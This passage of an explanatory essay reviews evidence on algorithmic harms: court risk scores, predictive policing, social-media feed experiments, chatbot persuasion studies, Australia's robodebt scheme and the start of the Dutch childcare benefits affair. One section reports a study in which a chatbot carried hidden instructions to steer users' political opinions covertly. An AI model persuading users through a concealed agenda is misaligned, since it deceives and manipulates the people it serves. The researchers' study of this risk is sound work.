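Pennsylvania's judges made even less use of their sentencing score, which the state introduced in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 15 judges, as well as probation officers and sentencing officials, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the score. The sample is small, and only 17% of the judges she approached agreed to talk. But those who agreed were probably more familiar with risk scores than their colleagues, so actual use may have been even lower. The state sentencing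 commission's early analysis found that the score had no effect on sentences.

Distrust of computers was only a small part of the reason. Between 2017 and 2019, the commission received more than 100 public statements about the score, most of them hostile, and it removed the most controversial features one by one. It stopped showing judges the score. For defendants at low or high risk, the final version displays the words "Additional Information" to suggest that the judge order a background report. For everyone else it displays "NA". Some judges didn't know where to find the message, and Pruss recounts that one wondered whether it would come in an email or "a winter weather alert". Many judges thought the background reports were useless.

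Critics had warned that the score would worsen racial bias, and their pressure helped persuade the commission to redesign it to be harmless before any judge used it. The warning seems to have prevented the harm it described, though Virginia's experience makes it uncertain how much harm there was to prevent. The redesign also removed any chance that the score would keep people out of prison. Following its suggestion to order a background report might even have kept some low-risk defendants in jail longer, because a report can take 60 days.

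Elsewhere, judges have followed scores selectively. Pruss describes a study of Kentucky, where a score meant to get more people released before trial didn't increase releases overall. Judges overrode its lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for similar white ones, and the racial gap widened. By contrast, child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania used their own judgement to narrow a racial gap in an algorithm's recommendations.

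The clearest case of people obeying a score is US immigration detention, where the software at one point recommended "detain" for everyone. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that immigration officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain someone, and suggests that they may have lacked the independence to do so. Judges in the Virginia study, by contrast, overrode 57% of recommendations to keep a defendant out of jail or prison. The early assumption that a score decides what happens to a person was therefore fairly accurate for an agency whose staff take orders, but not for courts.

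### Two decades of federal recommendations

In federal courts, officers recommend whether a judge should detain a defendant before trial, and judges agree with them 87% of the time. Since 2009, officers have had a risk score, the Pretrial Risk Assessment, to help them. *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations* (Lowenkamp, Skeem and Montoya, 2024) examined 653,643 recommendations for black and white defendants from October 2004 to March 2024. On the study's trend line, officers were 1.68 times as likely to recommend detention for black defendants as for white ones at the start of that period, and 1.17 times as likely at the end.

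The federal courts now detain more than two-thirds of defendants, a rate that has risen for decades. The ratio of black to white detention rates can shrink simply because both rates rise. If officers recommended detention for 42% of black defendants and 25% of white ones, the ratio would be 1.68. If those figures rose to 70% and 60%, the ratio would fall to 1.17, although officers would be recommending detention for far more people of both races. Lowenkamp and colleagues adjusted for the rising detention rate and still found that the disparity had narrowed.

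The timing makes it plausible that the score contributed to the fall. The ratio had been rising slowly until October 2011, when officers first completed the score before more than half of hearings. It then dropped by about 0.08 and kept falling. But the courts had introduced the score everywhere, so there was no comparison group, and Lowenkamp and colleagues warn against concluding that the score caused the fall. Racial disparities in state prisons also narrowed during roughly the same period, which suggests that wider changes played a part. Lowenkamp had also helped to develop the score.

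These figures count against the prediction that the score would worsen racial disparities in federal recommendations, but they don't support the promise that scores would greatly reduce the number of people in jail. *The Federal Pretrial RAT*, a critical account from an advocacy project, points out that release rates fell while the score was in use, though it acknowledges that this doesn't prove the score caused the drop.

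### Predictive policing in Plainfield

Police departments bought software that predicted where crimes would happen, and critics feared a feedback loop. If the software learned from recorded crime, it would send officers to the neighbourhoods they already patrolled most. They would record more crime there, and the new records would seem to justify more patrols.

The best-known predictive policing program was PredPol, later renamed Geolitica. In 2023, The Markup checked 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, made between February and December 2018. Each was for a type of crime in a particular place. Police hadn't patrolled those places at the predicted times, so patrols could not have made good predictions look wrong by preventing the crimes. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a crime that someone later reported.

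Any prediction about one small area on one day will usually be wrong, so that figure doesn't prove that the Plainfield predictions were no better than chance. In a hypothetical town of 600 blocks with a burglary every other day, a guess at a random block would be right once in 1,200 tries. Software that was right once in 200 would be six times better than guessing, but 199 of every 200 patrols it sent out would still find no burglary. The Plainfield result does show that the predictions were a poor guide for an officer deciding where to spend a shift.

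A Plainfield police captain told The Markup that he didn't think the department had used the predictions often, if at all. If he was right, the feared feedback loop is unlikely to have started there. According to research that Pruss cites, police in Los Angeles also resisted PredPol because they felt that managers could use it to monitor them. Neither case shows what would happen in a department that consistently followed the predictions. Even inaccurate predictions could cause the loop, since officers who go to the wrong place can still stop people and record minor offences there.

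Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, hired Geolitica's engineers and acquired some of its technology. SoundThinking also sells software for directing patrols, so predictive policing continued after the PredPol product ended.

### Where courts still use scores

Courts have kept using risk scores despite disappointing results. Stevenson and Doleac's 2023 appendix lists 27 states that used them in sentencing and six more where at least one county used or permitted them, almost the same as in their 2019 count. Lowenkamp and colleagues cite an advocacy group's estimate that 60% of Americans live in a jurisdiction that has adopted a risk score for decisions before trial. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) tested how well the PSA worked in a South Dakota county that uses it.

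Researchers are still developing new scores. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on a trial of the PSA in Utah, one of a series of trials with similar designs. Utah's judges make their first bail decision from paper files, without a live hearing, so they lack much of the information they might otherwise weigh against the score. Results from Dane County may therefore not apply there.

Dane County announced that it would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, before the final results of its trial were available (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The county's justice council was due to learn those results in January 2024 (Dane County Community Justice Council, 2024, *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study*).

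## Experiments on filter bubbles and targeted persuasion

The fear of filter bubbles is that personalised ranking narrows what people see, that this narrowing changes what they believe, and that the change drives political camps further apart. Either of the first two claims can be true without the one after it. Someone whose feed shows only sources they agree with may have held the same opinions before, and someone who changes their mind about taxes may not come to dislike the other party.

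The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a stronger claim about YouTube in the New York Times in 2018. She argued that its recommendations led viewers to ever more extreme videos, from Donald Trump's rallies to white supremacist rants, and that it might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, call this progression a rabbit hole, as distinct from a filter bubble, which only serves more of the same kind of content.

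A social media company can test claims about filter bubbles and targeted persuasion more easily than a court can test a risk score, because the company can give randomly chosen users a different feed. But companies rarely let outsiders run these experiments, and for years much of the evidence came from records of which websites people visited.

### How one-sided the feeds were

Those records suggested that relatively few Americans had a heavily skewed information diet, according to Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. Liu and colleagues describe similar work on YouTube, which found that people who watched political videos often arrived through links on other sites and that viewers of extreme channels tended to be subscribers. These patterns suggest that viewers chose what to watch, though a recommendation could have introduced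 them to a channel.

Nyhan and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook, so they could examine users' feeds directly. In the summer of 2020, the median adult user in the US got 50.4% of what they saw on Facebook from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources with opposing politics. Only 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Political posts and news each made up about 7% of the median user's feed.

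These figures don't show how much the ranking contributed, since people befriend and follow those who agree with them anyway. A better test is to compare a ranked feed with one that shows the newest posts first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, and Iyer (2023) gives the figures in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of the ranked Facebook feed and 48.1% of the chronological one, but opposing sources also supplied more of the ranked feed, 20.7% against 18.7%. The ranking mainly displaced sources without a clear leaning, and with either feed people saw about 2.6 posts from their own side for every post from the other.

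For political news alone, ranking seems to have mattered more. Another study in the same project tracked links to political news among 208 million Facebook users. Liberals and conservatives overlapped less in the stories they saw than in the stories available to them, and still less in the stories they clicked on, liked or shared. The ranking therefore somewhat narrowed what people saw, but most people were still far from being in a complete filter bubble.

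### Three months with a different feed

Guess and colleagues also tested whether the ranking changes what people believe. In August 2020, they recruited adult volunteers through invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds, and gave a random group chronological feeds for three months around the presidential election. Volunteers who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Removing the ranking cut the volunteers' use by about a fifth.

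It also cut the uncivil posts the volunteers saw on Facebook by 43% and increased the content they saw from untrustworthy sources by 69%. But their political knowledge and opinions did not change significantly, and neither did their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own political side than toward the other.

Nyhan and colleagues cut one-sided content more directly. In their experiment with 23,377 volunteers, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources, including nonpolitical posts, down the feeds of a randomly chosen group from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. Opposing sources supplied 27.9%, compared with 20.7% for the control group.

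None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, including affective polarization, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. They also found no effects in 272 comparisons within groups such as strong partisans or people with little digital experience. When those in the treatment group did see a like-minded post, they were more likely to react to it than people in the control group.

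A third experiment hid all reshared posts, which cut political news in participants' feeds by more than half. Participants ended up knowing less about current events but were not significantly less polarized.

Together, these large, careful experiments are good evidence that one-sided feeds were not shifting opinions much during those three months, but weaker evidence about the years before. Ranking also still affected what people with chronological feeds saw, because they saw posts that their friends had found through ranked feeds. The project's leaders, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, acknowledged that they didn't know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that three months may be too short, that the platforms had been around too long, or that people get information from many other places.

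Meta's involvement is another reason to interpret the results cautiously. The company could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the collaboration, judged the studies rigorous but said that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

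Liu and colleagues avoided that problem by building a website that imitated YouTube. They ran four experiments on it between 2021 and 2024, with 8,883 people in total. In three of the experiments, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, chose the next one from four recommendations, and continued for up to five videos. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while the others saw an even split. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

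The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. The recommendations significantly affected policy views in only one experiment, on the minimum wage, where they made conservatives and one group of moderates slightly more conservative, by 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The side taken by the opening video also slightly affected moderates, which suggests that the experiments could detect persuasion where it occurred.

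The fourth experiment tested whether a "rabbit hole" of increasingly extreme videos changes viewers' opinions. Participants could not choose their videos. Some watched a sequence about the minimum wage that became steadily more extreme, and others watched one that stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme sequence made no difference to their opinions.

Liu and colleagues call their work arguably "the most credible test of the phenomenon to date", but the slanted recommendations were a mild treatment. Participants made at most four choices each, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points is about a quarter to half of one video per person. A change that small could hardly have transformed anyone's opinions. The rabbit-hole experiment was a stronger test of the effects of extreme videos, but it also lasted only one session.

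The researchers also found that YouTube's real recommendations did not grow more extreme from one video to the next. But they collected the recommendations after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, and without the viewing histories that YouTube uses to personalise them. Tufekci could still have been right about the recommendations of 2018.

### Posts that attack the other side

The experiments above all changed which side people heard from, or how extreme it was. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, instead changed how much hostility people saw. During the US election campaign in the summer of 2024, they recruited users of X (formerly Twitter), who installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds without the company's cooperation.

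A language model scored each political post on eight criteria, such as animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that met at least four criteria counted as hostile. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent seven days moving hostile posts down one group's feeds and adding more of them to another's. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the experiment.

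Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each shift to about three years of change in the country as a whole, but this doesn't mean the effect would last three years. The final survey came the day after the experiment, and by then the extra anger and sadness participants felt while scrolling had already faded.

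The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling, so either effect could be very small. The results are less likely to be a fluke because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as predicted.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, two computer scientists disagreed about what the new experiment meant for the Facebook results. Daniel Gayo Avello thought it appeared to contradict them. Walter Quattrociocchi thought it helped to explain them, because changing a feed's political slant often does little, while changing its hostility has a measurable effect.

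The amounts of content involved support Quattrociocchi. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of participants' feeds on X, and the extension removed nine-tenths of them, or nearly 10% of the feed. On Facebook, uncivil posts made up about 3% of the feed, and the switch to chronological order removed less than half of them, or about 1.4% of the feed. The definitions of "hostile" and "uncivil" differ, but the treatment on X was clearly much stronger. It also worked differently from a filter bubble, because a feed full of attacks on the other party can make people dislike that party more even if they regularly see its members' posts.

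### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Facebook experiments removed or altered the ranked feed of people who already had one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of giving people a ranked feed. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers, who worked independently of X, recruited Americans who used the platform at least several times a month, 76% of whom had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

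Gauthier and colleagues then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. This created two experiments among the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. About half of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed switched to the algorithmic one, and about half of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed switched to the chronological one. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who stayed on their original feed.

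| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization.

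The gains in the middle column are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 4.7-point shift, for example, runs from 0.7 to 8.7. But when the researchers combined all their questions about policy and current events into one index, it moved in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The group whose algorithm was switched off was three times as large, so its estimates are more precise and can rule out a reversal as large as the shifts in the middle column.

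Gauthier and colleagues also collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Political activists supplied 27.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% in the chronological one, while news organisations supplied 11.3% and 26.7%, respectively.

The algorithmic feed tilted conservative, which for many users was the opposite of a filter bubble. Among the political posts shown to Democrats, 9.3% were conservative in the algorithmic feed, compared with 5.4% in the chronological one. Democrats' opinions still hardly changed. The shifts seem to have come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish this firmly. If Republicans moved right while Democrats stayed put, the two parties' opinions moved further apart, even though their members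 didn't come to dislike each other more.

### Why switching off may change nothing

Switching the algorithm on and switching it off most likely had different effects because people keep following the accounts it has shown them. Participants who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed contains posts from everyone a user follows, so these activists' posts would still appear after the user switched the algorithm off.

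An experiment that switches users to a chronological feed can miss the algorithm's earlier effects on their opinions. Suppose a user follows 80 friends and news outlets, and over several years she also follows 20 activists the algorithm introduces to her. If a researcher then gives her a chronological feed for three months, recommended posts from strangers disappear, but the 20 activists remain. Her opinions may be the same as those of a similar user who kept the algorithm, even if the algorithm changed both users' opinions years earlier.

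This weakens the inference from the earlier null results. The Facebook experiments showed that a few months without the usual ranking did not undo any effect it had already had on opinions. That is consistent with ranking having no effect, but also with it having a lasting one. The finding that Facebook's ranking barely changed the balance between like-minded and opposing sources has the same problem, because the company's software may have suggested some of the pages and groups whose posts appeared in the chronological feed.

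Gauthier and colleagues think their explanation also fits experiments in which people left a platform altogether, losing both the ranking and the accounts they followed. Leaving Facebook for a time in 2018 reduced political polarization. In 2020, leaving it before the election seemed to reduce support for Trump, though the result fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

The explanation remains unproven, because nobody in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The two groups also differed from the start, as people with a chronological feed had chosen it and were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. The gap between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for personality. Their results apply to one platform in one summer, and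 a ranking that favoured both parties' activists equally might affect opinions differently.

### Cambridge Analytica and political advertisements

The fear of targeted persuasion became widespread in March 2018, when newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica had acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had not consented. The consultancy, which had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, advertised that it could infer people's personalities from such data and send each voter the message most likely to sway them. Researchers cannot rerun the 2016 election without the firm's advertisements, so the evidence comes from later tests of similar methods.

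One of these experiments removed political advertisements from people's feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge or polarization among Democrats or Republicans. Most of the presidential advertisements went to the parties' own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money. The campaigns were therefore using their data mostly to find donors, and much less to secretly win over opponents.

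Tailoring a message to its reader sometimes makes it more persuasive. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Ben Tappin and colleagues with advertisements on two subjects. Opinions on immigration policy shifted clearly only when people got messages chosen for them. On universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, randomly chosen messages worked too. Velez and colleagues describe the effects of such targeting as generally modest.

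### Chatbots against champion debaters

A chatbot can answer each person's objections at length, which no advertisement could do in 2018. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. In the first three of its four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a chatbot or a person, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research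 and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | Additional points for the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The chatbots' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much it changed people's minds, and false claims were about as effective as true ones. Participants mostly could not tell which persuaders had made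 things up.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the chatbot increased it by 21 pence.

Among participants whom the researchers surveyed again after five to ten months, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on willingness to donate again. A campaign would therefore need to reach people repeatedly or shortly before they vote. It would also need to get them to spend a quarter of an hour arguing about politics with a chatbot, which the participants had been paid to do.

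### A chatbot with a hidden purpose

Much of the alarm over Cambridge Analytica was about influence that people don't notice. Velez and colleagues tested this kind of influence with their own chatbot service, built to resemble commercial ones. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who first spent four weeks getting used to the service. In August 2026, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for the next eight weeks.

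One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against the user's view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that in a referendum on one of the questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the effect on the full set of questions is, though only barely.

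Covert persuasion failed partly because many people never saw the message. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it, so the researchers gave all participants economic news and suggested topics to discuss. By the end, 40% of the group still hadn't seen it. Those who had usually got a brief remark in a conversation about something else, and people who got more of these remarks were no more persuaded. The chatbot also aroused some suspicion. Its users rated it slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less inclined to keep using it.

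The gap between 1 and 21 points is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while people might have read the covert remarks weeks before the survey. Among participants who had a suitable conversation within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. But this group selected itself, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the effect of the open conversation faded as quickly as the effects did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, about 3 of the 21 points would remain after ten months.

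Velez and colleagues found more cause for concern in a smaller test they ran before the main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to be positive about it with some people and balanced with others. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A chatbot with a hidden slant can evidently have some influence when people discuss the relevant subject with it.

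The danger then depends on how often people bring up politics themselves. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations, and politics, public policy or social issues more broadly in under 6%. People may ask chatbots about elections more often in future, and a shift of 1 point could decide a close vote. But the experiment is evidence against the worry that chatbots quietly change the political views of millions of people who ask about something else.

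### From individuals to whole societies

All these experiments compare individuals over days or months, but the original fear was about what platforms do to a country over many years. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* argues that Meta's experiments were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to US polarization. Changing the feed had an effect of less than 0.03 standard deviations on affective polarization, which has grown by 1.1 standard deviations nationwide.

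As a rough calculation, if social media had caused a fifth of that growth, or 0.22 standard deviations, spread evenly over 15 years, three months would account for less than 0.004 standard deviations. The smallest effect on affective polarization that Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect was 0.019, about five times as large. Their experiment would therefore probably have found no effect even if social media had been a major cause. The calculation isn't evidence that social media was a major cause, and the Integrity Institute sees other reasons to doubt it.

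Experiments on individuals also miss anything that affects both groups equally. For example, ranked feeds might reward angry politicians, so that candidates everywhere become angrier, including on television, and the average voter's feelings toward the other party fall from 40 degrees to 30 over ten years. If a researcher then gave half of a sample chronological feeds for three months, both halves would still see the same angry politicians and stay at 30 degrees. The experiment would find no effect, although ranked feeds had lowered the average by 10 degrees. Liu and colleagues recognise a version of this problem on YouTube, where recommendations influence which videos people make, because their experiments held the supply of videos fixed.

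The experiments could also miss effects on small groups. In 2020, a fifth of American Facebook users, nearly 48 million people, got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that these users reacted differently on average, but if one user in 10,000 became violent, a survey of 23,377 people would not reveal it.

Better experiments could remove some of these limits. Researchers could assign whole networks of friends to the same feed, so that ranked posts don't spread from one group to the other. They could also start with new users who haven't yet built up a list of accounts to follow.

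## Inquiries into automated welfare debts and mistaken arrests

Most of the evidence about automated welfare decisions comes from inquiries held after the harm, because no government would let researchers send false debts to randomly chosen people. Investigators start with the people who were harmed and work back to the cause, often with legal powers that academics lack. Australia's royal commission on robodebt, the automated pursuit of welfare debts, obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses. The overview chapter of its findings, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), lets readers check O'Neil's claim that automated verdicts were beyond dispute or appeal.

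### How averaging created a debt

Australia calculates unemployment benefit by the fortnight. Claimants report what they earned in each one, and the benefit falls as earnings rise. The tax office receives yearly totals from employers, who don't have to say when in the year a person worked. Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016, compared the two sets of records. If they differed, the Department of Human Services wrote to ask the claimant for an explanation. If the claimant didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight, and the department demanded repayment of any overpayment this produced.

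Suppose a single person without children earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses the job, and lives on benefit from January to June. The employer has reported only the total for the July-to-June financial year. According to Services Australia's *A guide to Australian Government payments*, the full benefit in 2016 was A$527.60 a fortnight. It fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$102 and A$252 a fortnight, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that.

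| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income assumed by the software | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None | A$527.60 |
| Benefit due on the assumed income | None claimed | A$3.80 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$523.80 |

An income of A$1,000 cuts the benefit by A$75 for the first band and A$448.80 for the second. Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to A$6,809, or about A$7,490 with the 10% penalty that the department often added. The person owes nothing. (The calculation leaves out a minor concession that let people who had been out of work earn a little more before losing benefit.)

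Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, had a debt of this kind. She had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then claimed a student payment for the second. Uneven income like hers was common. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed official data for the royal commission and summarised the results in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Of the people on unemployment benefit who had any earnings, only about 5% had a stable income over the year, and among those on youth payments it was less than 3%. Averaging could also favour a claimant by hiding a real overpayment.

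### Who had to prove what

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years without causing a scandal. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, an investigation by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, describes the older process. The comparison produced roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most suspicious, asking employers for details if necessary. According to Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report, about a quarter of the discrepancies found in 2009–10 were resolved with proof that the person had received the right amount.

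Under robodebt, the department expected to carry out 783,000 reviews in 2016–17. It could attempt so many because its staff would no longer contact employers. Claimants had to find the evidence themselves for jobs they had held up to five years earlier, and some of the employers had gone out of business. The department's website had told claimants to keep payslips for only six months. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance team's telephone number to push people onto the website.

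Many people never answered the department's letters, which went to the last address it had. For a former claimant, that address might be years old. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so officials had good reason to expect that averaging would be the normal outcome. By late January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

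### Advice that nobody wanted

Government lawyers had spotted the flaw before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit law, pointed out that entitlement depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight. In February 2015 officials told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved it, and no legislation followed.

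By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts. Catherine Holmes, the retired judge who led the royal commission, concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Instead, the Department of Social Services got a new opinion from one of its lawyers that averaging was permissible "as a last resort". The opinion cited no statute or case. The department gave it to the ombudsman's office, at first without the contrary advice from 2014. Glenn then reported that the debts were accurate, based on the information available to the department when it made each decision. Ministers used his report to answer critics for the next two years.

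Claimants could appeal to a tribunal, and some won because its members held that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those people's debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. The law required the government to take account of such rulings. If officials thought them mistaken, they could have tested the point by appealing to the tribunal's higher level, but they didn't. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other claimants had no easy way to learn about them. O'Neil's phrase therefore does not quite fit robodebt, because people could dispute the verdicts, although a successful appeal helped only the person who brought it.

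Holmes called robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permitted, but nobody asked for the final version. The government consulted the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser, only after two Federal Court cases, one of them Amato's. The Solicitor-General agreed with the critics in September 2019, and a minister ended the practice that November.

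Holmes's findings also show how much an inquiry's conclusions depend on the investigator's powers. When a judge approved the first settlement of a class action in 2021, he said there was little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. That was reasonable given the documents he had. Two years later, with many more documents, Holmes found dishonesty and collusion to conceal that the scheme had no legal basis.

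### The bill

According to the court's summary of that first settlement, Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest, and paid another A$112 million, including legal costs.

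The royal commission's evidence reopened the case. Two claimants argued that the 2021 settlement was unfair in light of documents their lawyers had never seen, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*. The government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation without admitting liability, and the court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered claims. The claimants' side had asked the court to set aside A$71 million for the company that financed the lawsuit, which would leave an average of roughly A$3,200 per registered claimant. People who want an individual assessment of their losses will wait until at least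 mid-2028.

SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This is close to the sum of the cancelled and refunded debts and the two settlements, so most of it is money that people never owed the government. Robodebt was the largest part of the original budget package, which was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

These figures leave out the most serious harm. Bereaved relatives told the court and the commission about suicides that followed demands for payment, and nobody has a reliable count of such deaths. The new settlement allows claims where a debt "materially contributed" to a death.

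### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, parents receive an allowance towards childcare and pay the rest. For years the tax authority reclaimed the entire allowance if a parent could not show that they had paid their full share. For example, a parent with childcare costs of €10,000 and an allowance of €8,000 had to pay €2,000. If they could prove payments of only €1,500, they owed the full €8,000. A proportionate rule would have recognised costs of €9,500 and an allowance of 80% of that, or €7,600, so the parent would have owed €400. If officials also labelled the parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence, they could refuse a payment plan.

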